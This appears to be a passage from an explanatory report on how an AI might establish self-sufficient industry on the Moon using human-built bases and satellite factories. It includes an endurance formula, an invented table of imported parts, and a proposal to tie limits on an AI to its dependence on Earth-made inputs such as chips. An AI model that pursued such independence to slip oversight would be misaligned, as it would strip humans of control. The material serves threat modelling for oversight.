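An AI might not have to launch most of a seed if people had already installed the equipment off Earth for their own reasons. In August 2026, Musk told investors that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, "faster than you think". Kovac quotes Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, who thinks the plan makes economic sense because launching from the Moon takes less fuel. Propellant is a small part of the cost of a launch, so most of the saving would have to come from using smaller rockets.

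NASA intends to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. China plans to land astronauts by 2030 and to build a basic research station with Russia and other partners by about 2035. Its Chang'e 8 mission, planned for around 2029, is meant to test the use of local materials. None of these projects needs full closure to succeed.

An existing research base or satellite factory would reduce the mass an independent industry had to bring. In NASA's 1980 design, the paving robots, mining robots and solar canopy together weigh 38 tons. If a base already had equivalent floors, excavators and power, the remaining seed would weigh about 32 to 115 tons instead of 70 to 153. A research base would contribute mainly power, landing pads and experience of what breaks. A satellite factory could also contribute metal refining, machine tools, assembly robots and a large store of electronics.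 If it made 10,000 tons of satellites a year and 5 percent of their mass was imported electronics, a one-month supply would weigh about 42 tons.

For such a factory, the important figure would be how long it could run if deliveries stopped. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates this separately for each essential item:

Endurance = (stock − minimum needed) ÷ (yearly use − yearly local production)

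The item that runs out first sets the limit for the whole system. In this invented example, the factory makes none of the three items and can use its entire stock:

| Imported item | Stock | Yearly use | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 6,000 kg | 500 kg | 12 years |
| Bearings | 120 kg | 40 kg | 3 years |
| Seals | 30 kg | 60 kg | 6 months |

If imports stopped, the factory could run for six months on its stocks. Making its own seals would reduce its imports by only 10 percent but would let it run for three years after a cutoff. Making bearings as well would extend that to 12 years. A regulator that tracked only the total mass of imports would miss most of this change, so it would need to know which kinds of parts still came from Earth and how large the stocks were.

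Potapov suggests tying limits on an AI to its continued access to critical inputs. Those limits would weaken each time the industry became able to make another essential part, and companies would have commercial reasons to make as many parts as they could. Chips are likely to be among the last imports, so the arrival of chip-making equipment on the Moon would be a major warning, especially if that equipment could make AI processors and its own replacement parts.
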